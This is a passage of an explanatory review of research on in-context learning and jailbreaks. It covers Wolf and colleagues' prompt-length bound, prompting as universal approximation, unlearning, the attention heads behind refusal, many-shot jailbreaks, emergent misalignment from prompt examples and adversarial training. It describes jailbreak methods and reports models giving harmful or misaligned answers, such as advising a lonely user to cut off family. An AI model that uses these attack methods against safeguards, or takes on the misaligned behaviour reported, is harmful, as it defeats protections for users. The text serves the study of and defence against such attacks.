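Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making bad behavior rarer adds little to the length of the prompt. For models in Meta's LLaMA family, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30, so α is between 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. They put β between 5 and 20. With ε set to 0.1, the theorem guarantees a successful prompt of between two and seven sentences.

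Other common protections make little difference to this result. If a developer samples many answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the bound on prompt length grows by the logarithm of the number of answers, divided by β. Choosing among 1,000 answers adds less than one and a half sentences when β is 5. An opening instruction to behave well lengthens the required prompt in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to write more to outweigh the model's own polite replies.

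Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so to test the theory the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it in place of the bad component. They sampled sentences from this copy and gave them to the ordinary version as a prompt. From the first few sentences, they estimated that the ordinary version would become disagreeable too after about three, and it did so after about that many. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

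A further measurement suggests that safety training may partly counteract its own effect. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times as large after safety training as before. Their conjecture, which they leave open, is that the training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behavior, so that each bad sentence is stronger evidence. In the worked example above, multiplying the logarithm of the ratio by five would raise the ratio from 4 to 1,024, and two examples would then be enough to overturn a prior of 1 in a million.

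### What the theorem leaves out

The most obvious way around the theorem is to limit prompt length, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge could protect a model in theory. But at the values they measured, the prompts needed are only a few sentences long, and no useful context window is that short. The limit would matter only if a defense made β very small. With β at 0.00001, for instance, an α of 1 in 66 million would require a prompt of about two million sentences.

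The assumption that bad behavior forms a lasting component is more questionable. Wolf and colleagues summarize their result as covering any behavior that a model has a finite probability of exhibiting, but the theorem also requires this assumption. A model could insult the user in 1% of its replies, at random, whatever the prompt contains. No prompt would make it insult the user more often, even though insults have a finite probability. The probability that L replies in a row are all insults is 0.01^L, so a component that always insults can have a weight α of at most 0.01^L, and log 1/α is at least 4.6 × L. Each insult is about 100 times likelier under this component than under the rest of the model, so β is about 4.6. The prompt that the theorem guarantees is therefore longer than L, however large L is, and never fits in the window.

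This imaginary model meets the first condition of selective suppression, and the theorem does not prevent it from learning other things from its prompt. Whether real models resemble it is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggest that Llama 2 did not, since a few sentences could bring out its bad behavior as a consistent character. They present the split into two components as one model of this behavior that is simple enough to analyze, and they leave it to later work to find out how real models divide.

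A more recent proof relies entirely on prompts of unlimited length. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) shows that a system with one adversarial prompt has infinitely many. If there were only finitely many, one would be the longest. But anyone could make a longer one that still works by starting it with a harmless request and an instruction to ignore that request. The proof holds as long as the system obeys that instruction, but it doesn't apply to a model with a fixed context window, which accepts only finitely many prompts. The proof also assumes that one adversarial prompt exists, so it cannot show that every model has one.

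### In-context learning as temporary fine-tuning

In *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023), the philosopher Raphaël Millière bases his argument on how in-context learning works inside the network. Almost all current language models are transformers, which rely on a step called attention. This step compares the current position in the text with earlier ones and combines information from those that match. Millière draws on research suggesting that attention can imitate gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training.

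A small case shows how this is possible. Suppose that the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and that a simple linear model has to predict the output for a new input x. If its weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, leads to the prediction

ŷ = η · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

A model freshly trained on the earlier examples would answer a new input with a sum of the earlier outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. A simplified form of attention computes the same sum, so it can produce the same answer without any change to the model's weights.

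If in-context learning is a kind of temporary fine-tuning, each question-and-answer pair in a prompt acts like a training example. Millière infers that a prompt can undo a model's safety training for as long as the prompt lasts. He cites other researchers' finding that ordinary fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs made a model violate its safety rules more than 99% of the time. He also cites evidence that fine-tuning changes which task a model identifies from its prompt without erasing its underlying abilities. He concludes that developers cannot easily constrain what a model learns from dangerous prompts without making it less useful in general, and that longer context windows will make the problem worse.

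The evidence from toy models does not fully support the conclusion. Millière acknowledges that most of the research concerns small models under simplifying assumptions, though he cites one extension to a more realistic setting. The argument also doesn't directly cover jailbreaks that contain no examples, only a role to play or a story to continue. For these, he hypothesizes that the wording may select a persona the model learned during its original training.

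Evidence also suggests that prompts are considerably weaker than fine-tuning. *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, compares the two on a counting task that a small transformer had not learned. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, raised accuracy to 92%. Training the same number of values as a prefix, a set of vectors placed in front of the input at every layer, left accuracy at 0%. A prefix can do everything a text prompt can and more, so a text prompt would also have failed. The thesis explains this limitation by proving that, within an attention layer, a prefix cannot change the relative attention among parts of the remaining input and can only add a bias to the layer's output.

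This weakens the analogy with fine-tuning but does little to protect current models. Petrov found that prompts are good at bringing out skills a model already has, and a model that has merely learned to refuse still has the skills it refuses to use. Two years after Millière's first paper, *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) finds that training on human preferences is still far from fully effective against attacks that set a precedent for harmful behavior, including many-shot prompts.

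Even if the analogy were exact, the two kinds of learning might still be separable. Ordinary fine-tuning can be selective, since developers choose which weights may change and what to penalize. If a model has acquired its own learning procedure, further training might make that procedure selective too. Millière's argument shows why this could be difficult, but gives no reason to think it is impossible.

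### Prompts that can program a model

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) showed that a single attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given the right prefix. If a deployed model had this property, no behavior could be protected from prompting, because some prefix would make the model approximate whatever function an attacker wanted.

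The construction works like a table of answers. The inputs are points x on a sphere, and the prefix contains many other points p₁, p₂ and so on from the same sphere, each stored with the value that the desired function f has there. The attention head then computes

h(x) = Σ exp(λ x·pₖ) f(pₖ) / Σ exp(λ x·pₖ)

The product x·pₖ is largest when the two points are close together, so the output is an average of the stored answers, weighted toward those whose points are nearest to x. A larger λ concentrates the average on the nearest points. With enough points and a large enough λ, the average comes arbitrarily close to f(x). Petrov and colleagues extend the result to functions that turn one sequence into another, and show that a transformer with a few layers is enough for these. Switching to another architecture would not avoid the problem, since Petrov proves similar results for recurrent networks,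 which read a text one step at a time and do not use attention.

The prefixes can be extremely long. In the proof, the required length scales as ε^(−10 − 14m − 4m²), where ε is the permitted error and m is the dimension of the sphere. The theorem applies from m = 8, where the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 2^378, or about 10^114. Petrov acknowledges that the bound may be far from the true minimum, but as it stands it doesn't establish anything about prompts that would fit in a real context window.

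Petrov also chose the weights by hand. He considers them unlikely to arise from training on real data, so he leaves open whether the risk applies to deployed models. *Ask, and it shall be given* has the same limitation. It proves that there is a finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt, but a developer is free to build a different one.

Recent work weakens the objection about hand-built weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions. The network again produces a weighted average of stored values, so this ability does not require specially arranged weights. But the prompts are soft prompts, vectors calculated to suit the particular network. Someone typing text into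 a chatbot can only enter vectors that correspond to tokens. Anyone who can insert arbitrary vectors usually has the model's weights and could retrain it instead.

The table of answers also limits what an attacker gains. To make an attention head compute a harmful function this way, the attacker has to put the function's values in the prompt, and so must already know the harmful answers. The attack is little use for getting dangerous information. It matters more when the attacker wants to change how a model behaves, for example to make it insult people or misuse the tools it controls.

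Theorems of this kind can also support the opposite conclusion. Petrov cites an earlier proof that transformers, with suitable weights, can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. One such function takes a context and a request, gives a fixed refusal if the request is on a protected list, and otherwise responds as an ordinary model would after learning from the context. Because the function must be continuous, its output has to change gradually between protected and unprotected requests, but apart from that a transformer can represent selective suppression. The architecture is therefore no obstacle as long as someone can specify which requests belong on the list, although training might not find the right weights.

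### Deleting the bad pattern

Both the Bayesian formula and Wolf and colleagues' theorem fail if the bad pattern has a prior of exactly zero, because no amount of evidence can then raise its odds above zero. Safety training cannot bring the prior to zero, since it makes bad answers rare without ruling them out. Unlearning is meant to do better by removing chosen knowledge from a trained model. In the ideal case, called exact unlearning, the resulting model is indistinguishable from one that never saw the data to be removed.

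Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even this would not be enough, because a prompt can supply the missing knowledge. In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Its developer wants to stop it from reasoning about tigers and deletes the concept perfectly. A user then writes that the word "tiger" means a big, striped cat, and the model can discuss tigers as before. The developer could also delete "striped", but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

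In symbols, if M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning and X the forbidden material, there is a prompt for which

M̂(prompt + X) ≈ M(X)

The result also explains why a prior of zero is hard to achieve in a capable model. The developer can remove a pattern, but if the model can combine the remaining ones in new ways, a suitable prompt will lead it to reconstruct what was removed. Deleting all the patterns it is built from would remove useful knowledge, because harmless subjects share them. Shumailov and colleagues make the same point about chemistry, which a model needs to help with schoolwork and which someone could also use to make weapons.

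The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. Its tiger example favors the attacker because a tiger can be defined in one short sentence. Someone who wants a model to recover a large body of specialized knowledge would have to find that knowledge and fit it into the prompt. The less the model can work out for itself, the more the attacker has to know in advance. Deletion can therefore make misuse much harder, though not impossible. Deletion may work less well for behavior such as insults, since any model that understands ordinary language can follow a description of how to be rude.

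Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs, although they expect filters to have limits too. For example, a user can split a forbidden task into parts that each look innocent, and a refusal may reveal which information is dangerous. They also call for methods that limit a model's reasoning about forbidden subjects under any prompt.

Suppressing in-context learning for a particular behavior would itself depend on in-context learning. Suppose a model is trained not to discuss tigers, and a prompt describes a tiger under an invented name. The model can recognize the request as forbidden only if it learns from the prompt what the name means, but then it also has what it needs to answer. Developers therefore cannot protect a behavior against disguised requests by making the model ignore its context. The model must still learn what the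 prompt means, but what it learns must not change its decision to refuse.

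## Finding out whether harmful and useful adaptation share machinery

A model can keep learning from its prompt and still refuse harmful requests only if learning from the prompt and deciding whether to refuse are at least partly separate inside the network. Anil and colleagues' warning about shared circuits also depends on whether the two are separate. Researchers can investigate this by switching off parts of a model and measuring which abilities it loses.

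### Three possible answers

Harmful and useful adaptation might share a single mechanism, in which the same components pick up any pattern in the prompt, whether French vocabulary or insults, and reproduce it in the answer. A defense that stopped the insults would then stop the vocabulary too. Alternatively, the two might use entirely separate mechanisms. They might also share only the components that detect what the examples have in common, while later components determine, separately for harmful and useful patterns, whether the model acts on them. A defense could then change the later components without changing the shared ones.

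The usual tool for telling these apart is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero or with its average value and running the model again. Suppose that ablating a few components stops a model from imitating insults, while it still learns vocabulary from its prompt. This does not prove that the two are separate. Safety training already works against the insults, so slight damage to a single shared mechanism might end that imitation first. Neuropsychologists have the same difficulty with brain injuries, and they look for a double dissociation:

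| Components disabled | Harmful adaptation | Useful adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | disappears | unchanged |
| Set B | unchanged | disappears |

This result would rule out a single shared mechanism, because fragility cannot explain both rows. It would not distinguish a shared reader from fully separate mechanisms, because it is consistent with both. To distinguish them, researchers would also need to look for components whose removal ends both kinds of adaptation but leaves the model's other abilities intact.

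It is hard to show that an ablation left in-context learning unchanged. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that ablating most of the attention heads in a small model seemed to increase in-context learning. A model can predict some words from either general knowledge or the context, so when damage weakens its general knowledge, the context can improve its predictions more. An ablation study that reports only the gain from examples could therefore make damage look like improvement, so it should also report the score without examples.

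### Heads that copy and heads that carry a task

Attention heads are the units in a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them. Two kinds of head are the main candidates for the machinery of in-context learning.

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text has mentioned "Priya Raman" once and now reaches "Priya" again.

1. A head in an earlier layer has already added to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "Raman" carries the information that "Priya" came just before.
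2. The induction head compares the current token with these records, finds the match and directs most of its attention to "Raman".
3. It then raises the probability that "Raman" comes next.

To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt (2025, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*) gave models a sequence of 50 random tokens, then repeated it. For each token in the second copy, they measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed it in the first copy. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so a high score indicates matching.

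Function vectors, which Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues discovered independently in 2023, represent the task itself. A function vector is a list of numbers, taken from the outputs of certain heads, that stands for what the examples demonstrate, such as "give the opposite word". If researchers add it to the activations of a model that has seen no examples, the model often performs the task anyway. The heads that carry these vectors can be found in three steps:

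1. Run many prompts with correct examples of a task and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

In symbols, if p̃ is the shuffled prompt, ā the average output of head a, and y the correct answer, the head's score is

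S(a) = P(y | p̃, with a set to ā) − P(y | p̃)

Yin and Steinhardt computed both scores in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and compared the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models the two groups shared no heads, and in the others they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But in most models the function vector heads also ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. A researcher who removes a model's induction heads is therefore likely to remove some function vector heads by accident.

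This may explain much of the disagreement about which heads matter. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) had Llama-3-8B learn from ten examples to tell letter sequences like X H X H from random ones. Ablating the 1% of heads with the strongest induction behavior reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%, while ablating a random 1% reduced it to 85.9%. Ablating the top 3% of induction heads reduced it to 51.5%, about chance. On ordinary language tasks, ablating the induction heads removed most of the benefit of examples.

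Yin and Steinhardt ran a similar test but kept the top function vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy sharply, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

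The tasks also differed, since Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on natural-language tasks, while Crosbie and Shutova's letter sequences, such as X H X H, contain little except repetition. Crosbie and Shutova also blocked only the matching step in the top 1% of induction heads, leaving the rest of each head working. Accuracy on the letter sequences still fell to 65.3%, so matching itself contributes to some kinds of learning. Function vector heads seem to matter more when the examples define a task that the model has to apply to new words.

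One quick test of in-context learning compares a model's loss on the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. At least in the models above 345 million parameters, the result depends more on induction heads than on function vector heads. A defense could therefore pass this test even after destroying the function vector heads, which learning from examples mostly relies on.

Function vector heads are a good candidate for a shared reader because Yin and Steinhardt identified them by their average effect over many unrelated tasks. They also found that many of these heads began training as induction heads, which do general copying, and later became more specialized. None changed in the other direction. But neither study included harmful behavior, so they don't show whether a model uses the same heads for a prompt full of insults as for a prompt full of antonyms.

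### Removing the heads that copy errors

An earlier experiment did compare good and bad examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models text to classify, with examples whose labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, as when every positive review is labeled "negative". With 40 examples, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were wrong than when they were correct. The model was not merely confused, because on tasks with more than two labels it increasingly chose the same wrong label that the examples had used.

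Halawi and colleagues then read off the model's provisional answer after each layer. Accuracy rose similarly with correct and wrong examples until about layer 13, then diverged. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct examples fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Switching off just the attention heads in those layers had almost the same effect, which suggests that the heads caused the errors.

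The researchers then identified what they call false induction heads. When the model classifies a new input, these heads, which sit in its late layers, attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and make those labels more likely. Using a toy task in which a prompt might label vegetables as sports, the researchers selected five such heads, about 1% of the total. Removing them narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% across 14 other datasets, while accuracy with correct examples fell only slightly. Removing five random heads barely helped. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the selected heads narrowed the gap by about 15% on average, and on some datasets the gap widened.

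This is weak evidence of selective suppression because the datasets covered familiar tasks, such as judging sentiment or sorting news by topic. A model can partly do these without examples, so it could still score well after the ablation even if it had lost much of its ability to learn from its prompt.

The definition of these heads does not distinguish a mistaken label from an unusual one that the user intends. So a model may need the heads that Halawi and colleagues removed to learn an unusual rule from a user's examples.

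### Safety heads and continuation heads

More recent experiments have looked for the heads that control refusal. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied a jailbreak in which a phrase that invites the model to continue appears just after the user's message instead of inside it. Moving the phrase there makes Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comply with many more harmful requests.

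To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran each request in both forms, copied the activation of one head at a time from the jailbreak run into the ordinary run, and measured how the model's output changed. In Llama 2, a few heads in layers 15–17 and 25–27 stood out. The researchers then set the output of each important head to zero. They classed it as a safety head if harmful answers became more common and as a continuation head if they became rarer.

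Amplifying the heads had the opposite effects. The table gives the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded against Llama 2 on three sets of harmful requests, before and after Deng and colleagues multiplied the output of three heads of one kind by five.

| Requests | Unmodified | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 4.4 | 64.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 16.0 | 63.0 |
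| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 16.0 | 92.0 |

Safety heads have different functions in different models. Deng and colleagues asked the models to accept if a request was harmful and refuse if it was harmless, which separates recognizing harm from refusing. Switching off Llama 2's safety heads reduced the share of harmful requests it recognized from 89.0% to 51.5%. Qwen still recognized 97.1%, the same as before, so its safety heads appear to carry out the refusal after other components have recognized the harm.

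The two kinds of head have opposite effects on harmful answers, but a double dissociation would also require a measure of useful learning. The study's closest measure is how well the models follow detailed instructions while a steering method strengthens the safety heads and counteracts the continuation heads. Qwen's score fell from 72.5 to 61.6. Applying the method to random heads still lowered the score to 65.1, so most of the loss seems to come from the procedure and not from the particular heads. Following instructions is also different from learning a task from examples. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two 7B models and one kind of jailbreak. Many-shot prompts may work through different heads.

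Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, approached the question by measuring models' attention as they read jailbreak prompts. They expected jailbreaks to work by drawing attention away from the harmful request and toward the text wrapped around it. In three small open models, the wrapping text did draw attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. The other attention statistics they measured did not predict the outcome either.

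They then sampled 100 answers to one fixed jailbreak prompt. The same prompt, processed in much the same way, could lead a model to comply or refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, a simple classifier could often predict from the activations during the answer whether the model would comply. The signal was much weaker in Mistral-7B.

Gautam and colleagues also removed selected heads completely, which reduced harmful compliance and left behavior on harmless instructions nearly unchanged. Partly weakening the same heads had small and inconsistent effects. The researchers still regard the removal as "a coarse edit". As in the work by Deng and colleagues, the harmless prompts tested whether the model follows instructions, not whether it learns from examples.

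### Activation drift and the comparison with fine-tuning

One measurement suggests that bad examples impair the model's recognition of a harmful request, so reading and deciding may not be cleanly separate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, placed a harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt. They plotted these on two axes fitted to single harmful and harmless prompts.

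After one example, the activations lay among those of harmful prompts, which the models refuse. With 2, 4 and 8 examples, they moved steadily toward those of harmless prompts, and with 16 they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both showed this drift, which suggests that the examples change how the model represents the question before it decides whether to refuse.

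However, a plot with two axes leaves out most of what activations contain, and these axes come from single prompts, not long dialogues. Some of the movement might reflect the dialogue format or prompt length. Researchers could test this by checking whether the question's position on the plot stays the same after equally long dialogues with harmless examples.

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as a form of temporary fine-tuning on the harmful examples, and they describe the two processes as equivalent. Millière made a similar comparison, but they go further and derive a formula for the drift. Let Z(x; θ) be the activation for question x in a model with weights θ, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the model's loss on example i, which gives the direction in which training on that example would change the weights. For N examples and a step size η, the derivation is

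Z(x; θ − (η/N) Σ gᵢ) ≈ Z(x; θ) − (η/N) Σ ∇Z(x; θ) · gᵢ

The left side is the activation after one step of training on all the examples. The right side is a first-order approximation, which follows the slope of a function and ignores its curvature. It is accurate for small steps. For the function w², starting at w = 1, it gives 1.2 for a step of 0.1, and the true value is 1.21. For a step of 1, it gives 3, and the true value is 4.

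Moving from one cluster of activations to another may not be a small step, so the neglected terms may matter. The formula also averages over the examples, so if they all push in roughly the same direction, 16 of them move the activation about as far as one. The measured drift, however, grows with every doubling of the number of examples. To reproduce that growth, η would have to rise with the number of examples, which makes the approximation worse.

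More fundamentally, the derivation assumes that the context acts as a training step, then calculates what that step would do. To support the claim that this happens in a real model, Chen and colleagues rely on earlier research in which the context acts like a small change to a layer's weights. Their defense, which appends a single example of a refusal, fits the theory but could also work for other reasons.

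Even an exact equivalence would not settle whether harmful and useful adaptation share machinery. The formula applies to harmless and harmful examples alike, and only the direction of the step differs. This is compatible with one general learner that learns from different examples, but such a learner could still pass its results to a separate decision stage.

### Which examples carry over to new topics

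Many-shot jailbreaks also give some indication of what models learn from them. Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 examples on other subjects before asking it for deceptive content. Examples of discrimination alone had no effect, but examples from every harmful category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. They found the same pattern for most of the other categories they tested.

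Plain copying cannot easily explain this, because the varied examples contained no deception to copy. The model seems to have inferred a general rule from them, roughly that this assistant complies with any request. Examples from a single category fit a narrower rule equally well. A function vector could plausibly encode such a rule, because it represents a task independently of the particular words, but Anil and colleagues did not examine individual attention heads.

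They did find signs that the attack used ordinary learning. When they swapped the labels that mark who is speaking, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", the curve's starting height changed but its slope hardly did. Over successive examples, the model's internal representations of the new labels became more like those of the usual ones. Working out from context that an unfamiliar label means "assistant" is useful learning, and here it helped the attack, as we would expect if harmful and useful adaptation share machinery.

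Kim and colleagues did not reproduce the advantage of varied topics. In their tests on Llama and Qwen models, prompts that mixed harmful subjects were not consistently more effective than prompts about a single subject. They suggest that the source of the examples may matter, because they used public datasets while Anil and colleagues generated new examples with a model that had no safety training. Models may learn less from public examples if they already saw them during safety training.

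### Long prompts with nothing harmful in them

Learning may explain only part of the attack, because Kim and colleagues found that harmless text can also weaken refusals. They filled long prompts with harmful dialogues, harmless dialogues, ordinary prose or meaningless filler, then asked one of 50 clearly harmful questions. In the Llama models, harmless dialogues weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones, and so did filler text and a single harmless exchange repeated over and over.

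They also varied the number of examples in prompts of the same length, using 128, 512 or 2,048 examples to fill the full 128,000 tokens. The success rate depended mainly on prompt length and much less on the number of examples. If the model had been learning from each example, the number of examples should have mattered more than the length.

But in most of these experiments, the prompt opened with an instruction that encouraged misbehavior. The researchers chose this instruction because it showed the effects of length most clearly. With a harmless opening instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The results therefore show that long text can make an existing jailbreak more effective, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of long text alone.

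In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful examples weakened refusals and harmless ones had little effect, as the learning account predicts. Instruction tuning made the model more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. The tuning had evidently changed how the model responded to harmful examples without protecting its refusals in long prompts generally.

### From narrow examples to broad misbehavior

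Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues found that examples in the prompt can cause it too. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what triggers the effect by presenting the same eight pieces of reckless financial or sporting advice in different ways, including as an assistant's replies to earlier questions and as excerpts from documents. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro another 64 questions, mostly about unrelated matters such as philosophy or personal wishes.

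The financial advice produced seriously misaligned answers 30 percentage points more often when presented as an assistant's replies than when presented as documents. For the sporting advice, the difference was about 32 points. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap remained when the researchers kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime. For example, when asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model that had seen reckless replies recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home.

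Liu and colleagues then added an instruction to continue in the style of the documents. With the financial documents, the share of misaligned answers to the 35 unrelated questions rose from 0% to 54.3%. The instruction had no such effect with safe documents of equal length, so the increase depended on both the bad content and the instruction to continue it.

This is some of the clearest evidence for a separate decision, because the model received the same advice in both versions and evidently did not imitate everything it read. Another model, Grok 4.1, also responded differently depending on where the advice came from. When instructed to continue the pattern, it gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the financial advice came from its own earlier turns, but only 1% of the time if the same advice came from a software tool. Gemini followed both sources about equally.

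The finding does not show where in the network the model makes this decision. Liu and colleagues note that general instruction following would produce the same results, since a model told to imitate bad advice gives bad advice. They also looked for an internal signal in gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and found a direction in its activations that distinguished the prompts that asked the model to continue harmful text. But pushing the activations along that direction did not cause broad misbehavior, and pushing them the other way reduced it no more reliably than control directions did. Researchers may be able to read a signal that the model does not use, which is also a reason to be cautious about the drift that Chen and colleagues plotted.

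Liu and colleagues found that narrow examples caused broad misbehavior, while Anil and colleagues found that the effect of narrow examples did not carry over. These findings may be compatible, because Anil and colleagues asked for content that Claude 2.0 had learned to refuse, while most of Liu and colleagues' questions were ones that any model would answer. Narrow examples may be enough to change an assistant's attitude where nothing opposes the change, but too weak to overcome a refusal. The two effects also differ in how they respond to more examples. Many-shot jailbreaking becomes stronger between eight and 64 examples, whereas misaligned answers in Gemini after financial examples fell from about 40% to 8% over the same range, although Liu and colleagues tested this with only one set of examples.

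Liu and colleagues did not find the effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, though they screened these models with only 32 answers per condition. Since capable models of this kind clearly learn from their prompts, resistance to this form of harmful adaptation can evidently coexist with useful in-context learning. Showing that the resistance did not weaken useful in-context learning at all would require learning curves from the same models.

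When harmful behavior spreads, the model may be adopting a character more than learning a set of bad facts. Gautam and colleagues describe prompts made of biographical details about Hitler or Genghis Khan, each harmless alone, that together lead a model to adopt the person's identity and views. Fine-tuning experiments also point to a representation of character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of bad training data all engage the same small set of directions in a model's activations, and that these directions exist before fine-tuning.

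Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misbehavior from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misbehavior up to 45.4% of the time. Unlike the signal in gpt-oss-20B, these directions passed a causal test both when blocked and when added. If bad examples in a prompt act through the same directions, part of harmful adaptation uses a mechanism that learning vocabulary would not need. That remains to be tested, because the experiment changed the model's weights rather than its prompt.

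### The answer the evidence favors

These findings best fit a model in which one mechanism detects patterns in the context, whether harmful or useful, and separate mechanisms determine whether the model acts on them. A single mechanism that carried every pattern through to the output would not explain why identical advice changes a model's behavior in one role but not in another, or why a model sometimes complies with a jailbreak and sometimes refuses it despite processing it the same way. Fully separate mechanisms are hard to reconcile with the findings that adding examples strengthens a jailbreak along the same kind of curve as it improves trivia answers, and that the model adapts to unfamiliar speaker labels as the jailbreak examples accumulate.

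This answer deserves moderate confidence at most. The drift in activations suggests that bad examples may change how a model recognizes harm, in which case the decision depends partly on the output of the mechanism that reads the examples. The evidence also comes from different models and different attacks, and none of these studies found a double dissociation. A direct test would score the attention heads of one model twice, once on harmful examples and once on harmless tasks with arbitrary labels. It would then remove the top-scoring heads from each set in turn and compare both learning curves with a baseline of neutral text of the same length.

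## Training a model to resist bad examples

The most direct way to protect a behavior is to train the model on prompts full of bad examples, pairing each prompt with the answer the model should still give. Anil and colleagues tried this against many-shot jailbreaking and found that the attack still worked but needed more examples. Ackerman and Panickssery almost eliminated the attack this way, although they used a small model and fairly short prompts.

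### How the training works

A training prompt starts out as an ordinary many-shot attack, but the researchers replace the last bad answer with a good one, such as a refusal or a reply without insults. If c stands for the bad examples, q for the final question and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the good answer, training minimizes

Loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | c, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is computed only on the final answer, so the model reads the bad examples but isn't rewarded for producing them. If the loss covered the whole prompt, training would teach the model to write the insults in the examples while also teaching it not to write insults in its answer.

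A model could get a low loss on these prompts in unwanted ways, such as refusing everything that follows a long prompt or ignoring all examples. The rest of the training data has to include cases where these behaviors raise the loss.

Ackerman and Panickssery therefore added ordinary conversations of various lengths, some about science and some about everyday matters. These gave the model practice in replying normally late in a long prompt. Since all the assistant's replies in them were good, the loss covered every reply. They also added a few number-sequence puzzles, which a model can solve only by working out the rule from examples in the prompt.

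Anil and colleagues varied the attack prompts instead. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which makes eight combinations. The final answer was always good. Four of the combinations ended with a harmless question, two of them after harmful answers, so the model also had to keep helping people after a series of bad examples. Without such prompts, it might have learned to refuse any question that followed bad answers.

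### Training with up to ten examples

Anil and colleagues first tested whether ordinary safety training would eventually stop the attack. They measured the learning curve for insults at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the curve for deceptive content during reinforcement learning. The intercept rose as training continued, so the attack needed more examples, but the slope did not become shallower.

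Reinforcement learning can also change how strongly a model concentrates its probability on the most likely tokens, which affects every NLL. To see whether this explained the higher intercept, the researchers rescaled the model's probabilities using six temperature settings. The best setting lowered the curve only slightly, far less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

They then fine-tuned a model on the eight combinations for about 1.07 billion tokens, using 1 to 10 examples per prompt, and tested it with up to 30. Harmful answers became less likely at first, but each additional bad example still raised their probability about as much as before. This was true whether the questions in the examples were harmful or harmless. The floor of the curve did not move noticeably either.

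Reinforcement learning could be expected to work better than supervised training, which only shows the model good answers, because the model gets a low score when an attack leads it to produce a harmful answer. Anil and colleagues replaced the prompts normally used to teach harmlessness with attacks containing up to ten examples. They used a smaller model, which they identify as Claude Instant in an early version of the paper. Again the intercept rose and the slope stayed the same, even when attacks made up half of the training prompts.

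Training may have left the slope intact because the training prompts were short. If each bad example multiplies the odds of the bad pattern by four, as in the earlier Bayesian example, ten examples multiply them by about a million. If training lowers the starting odds to 1 in 100 million, the bad pattern still has a probability of only about 1% after ten examples. The model then gives good answers on nearly all its training prompts, so the loss does little to change how it responds to each example. But after 14 examples, the bad pattern is more likely than the good one.

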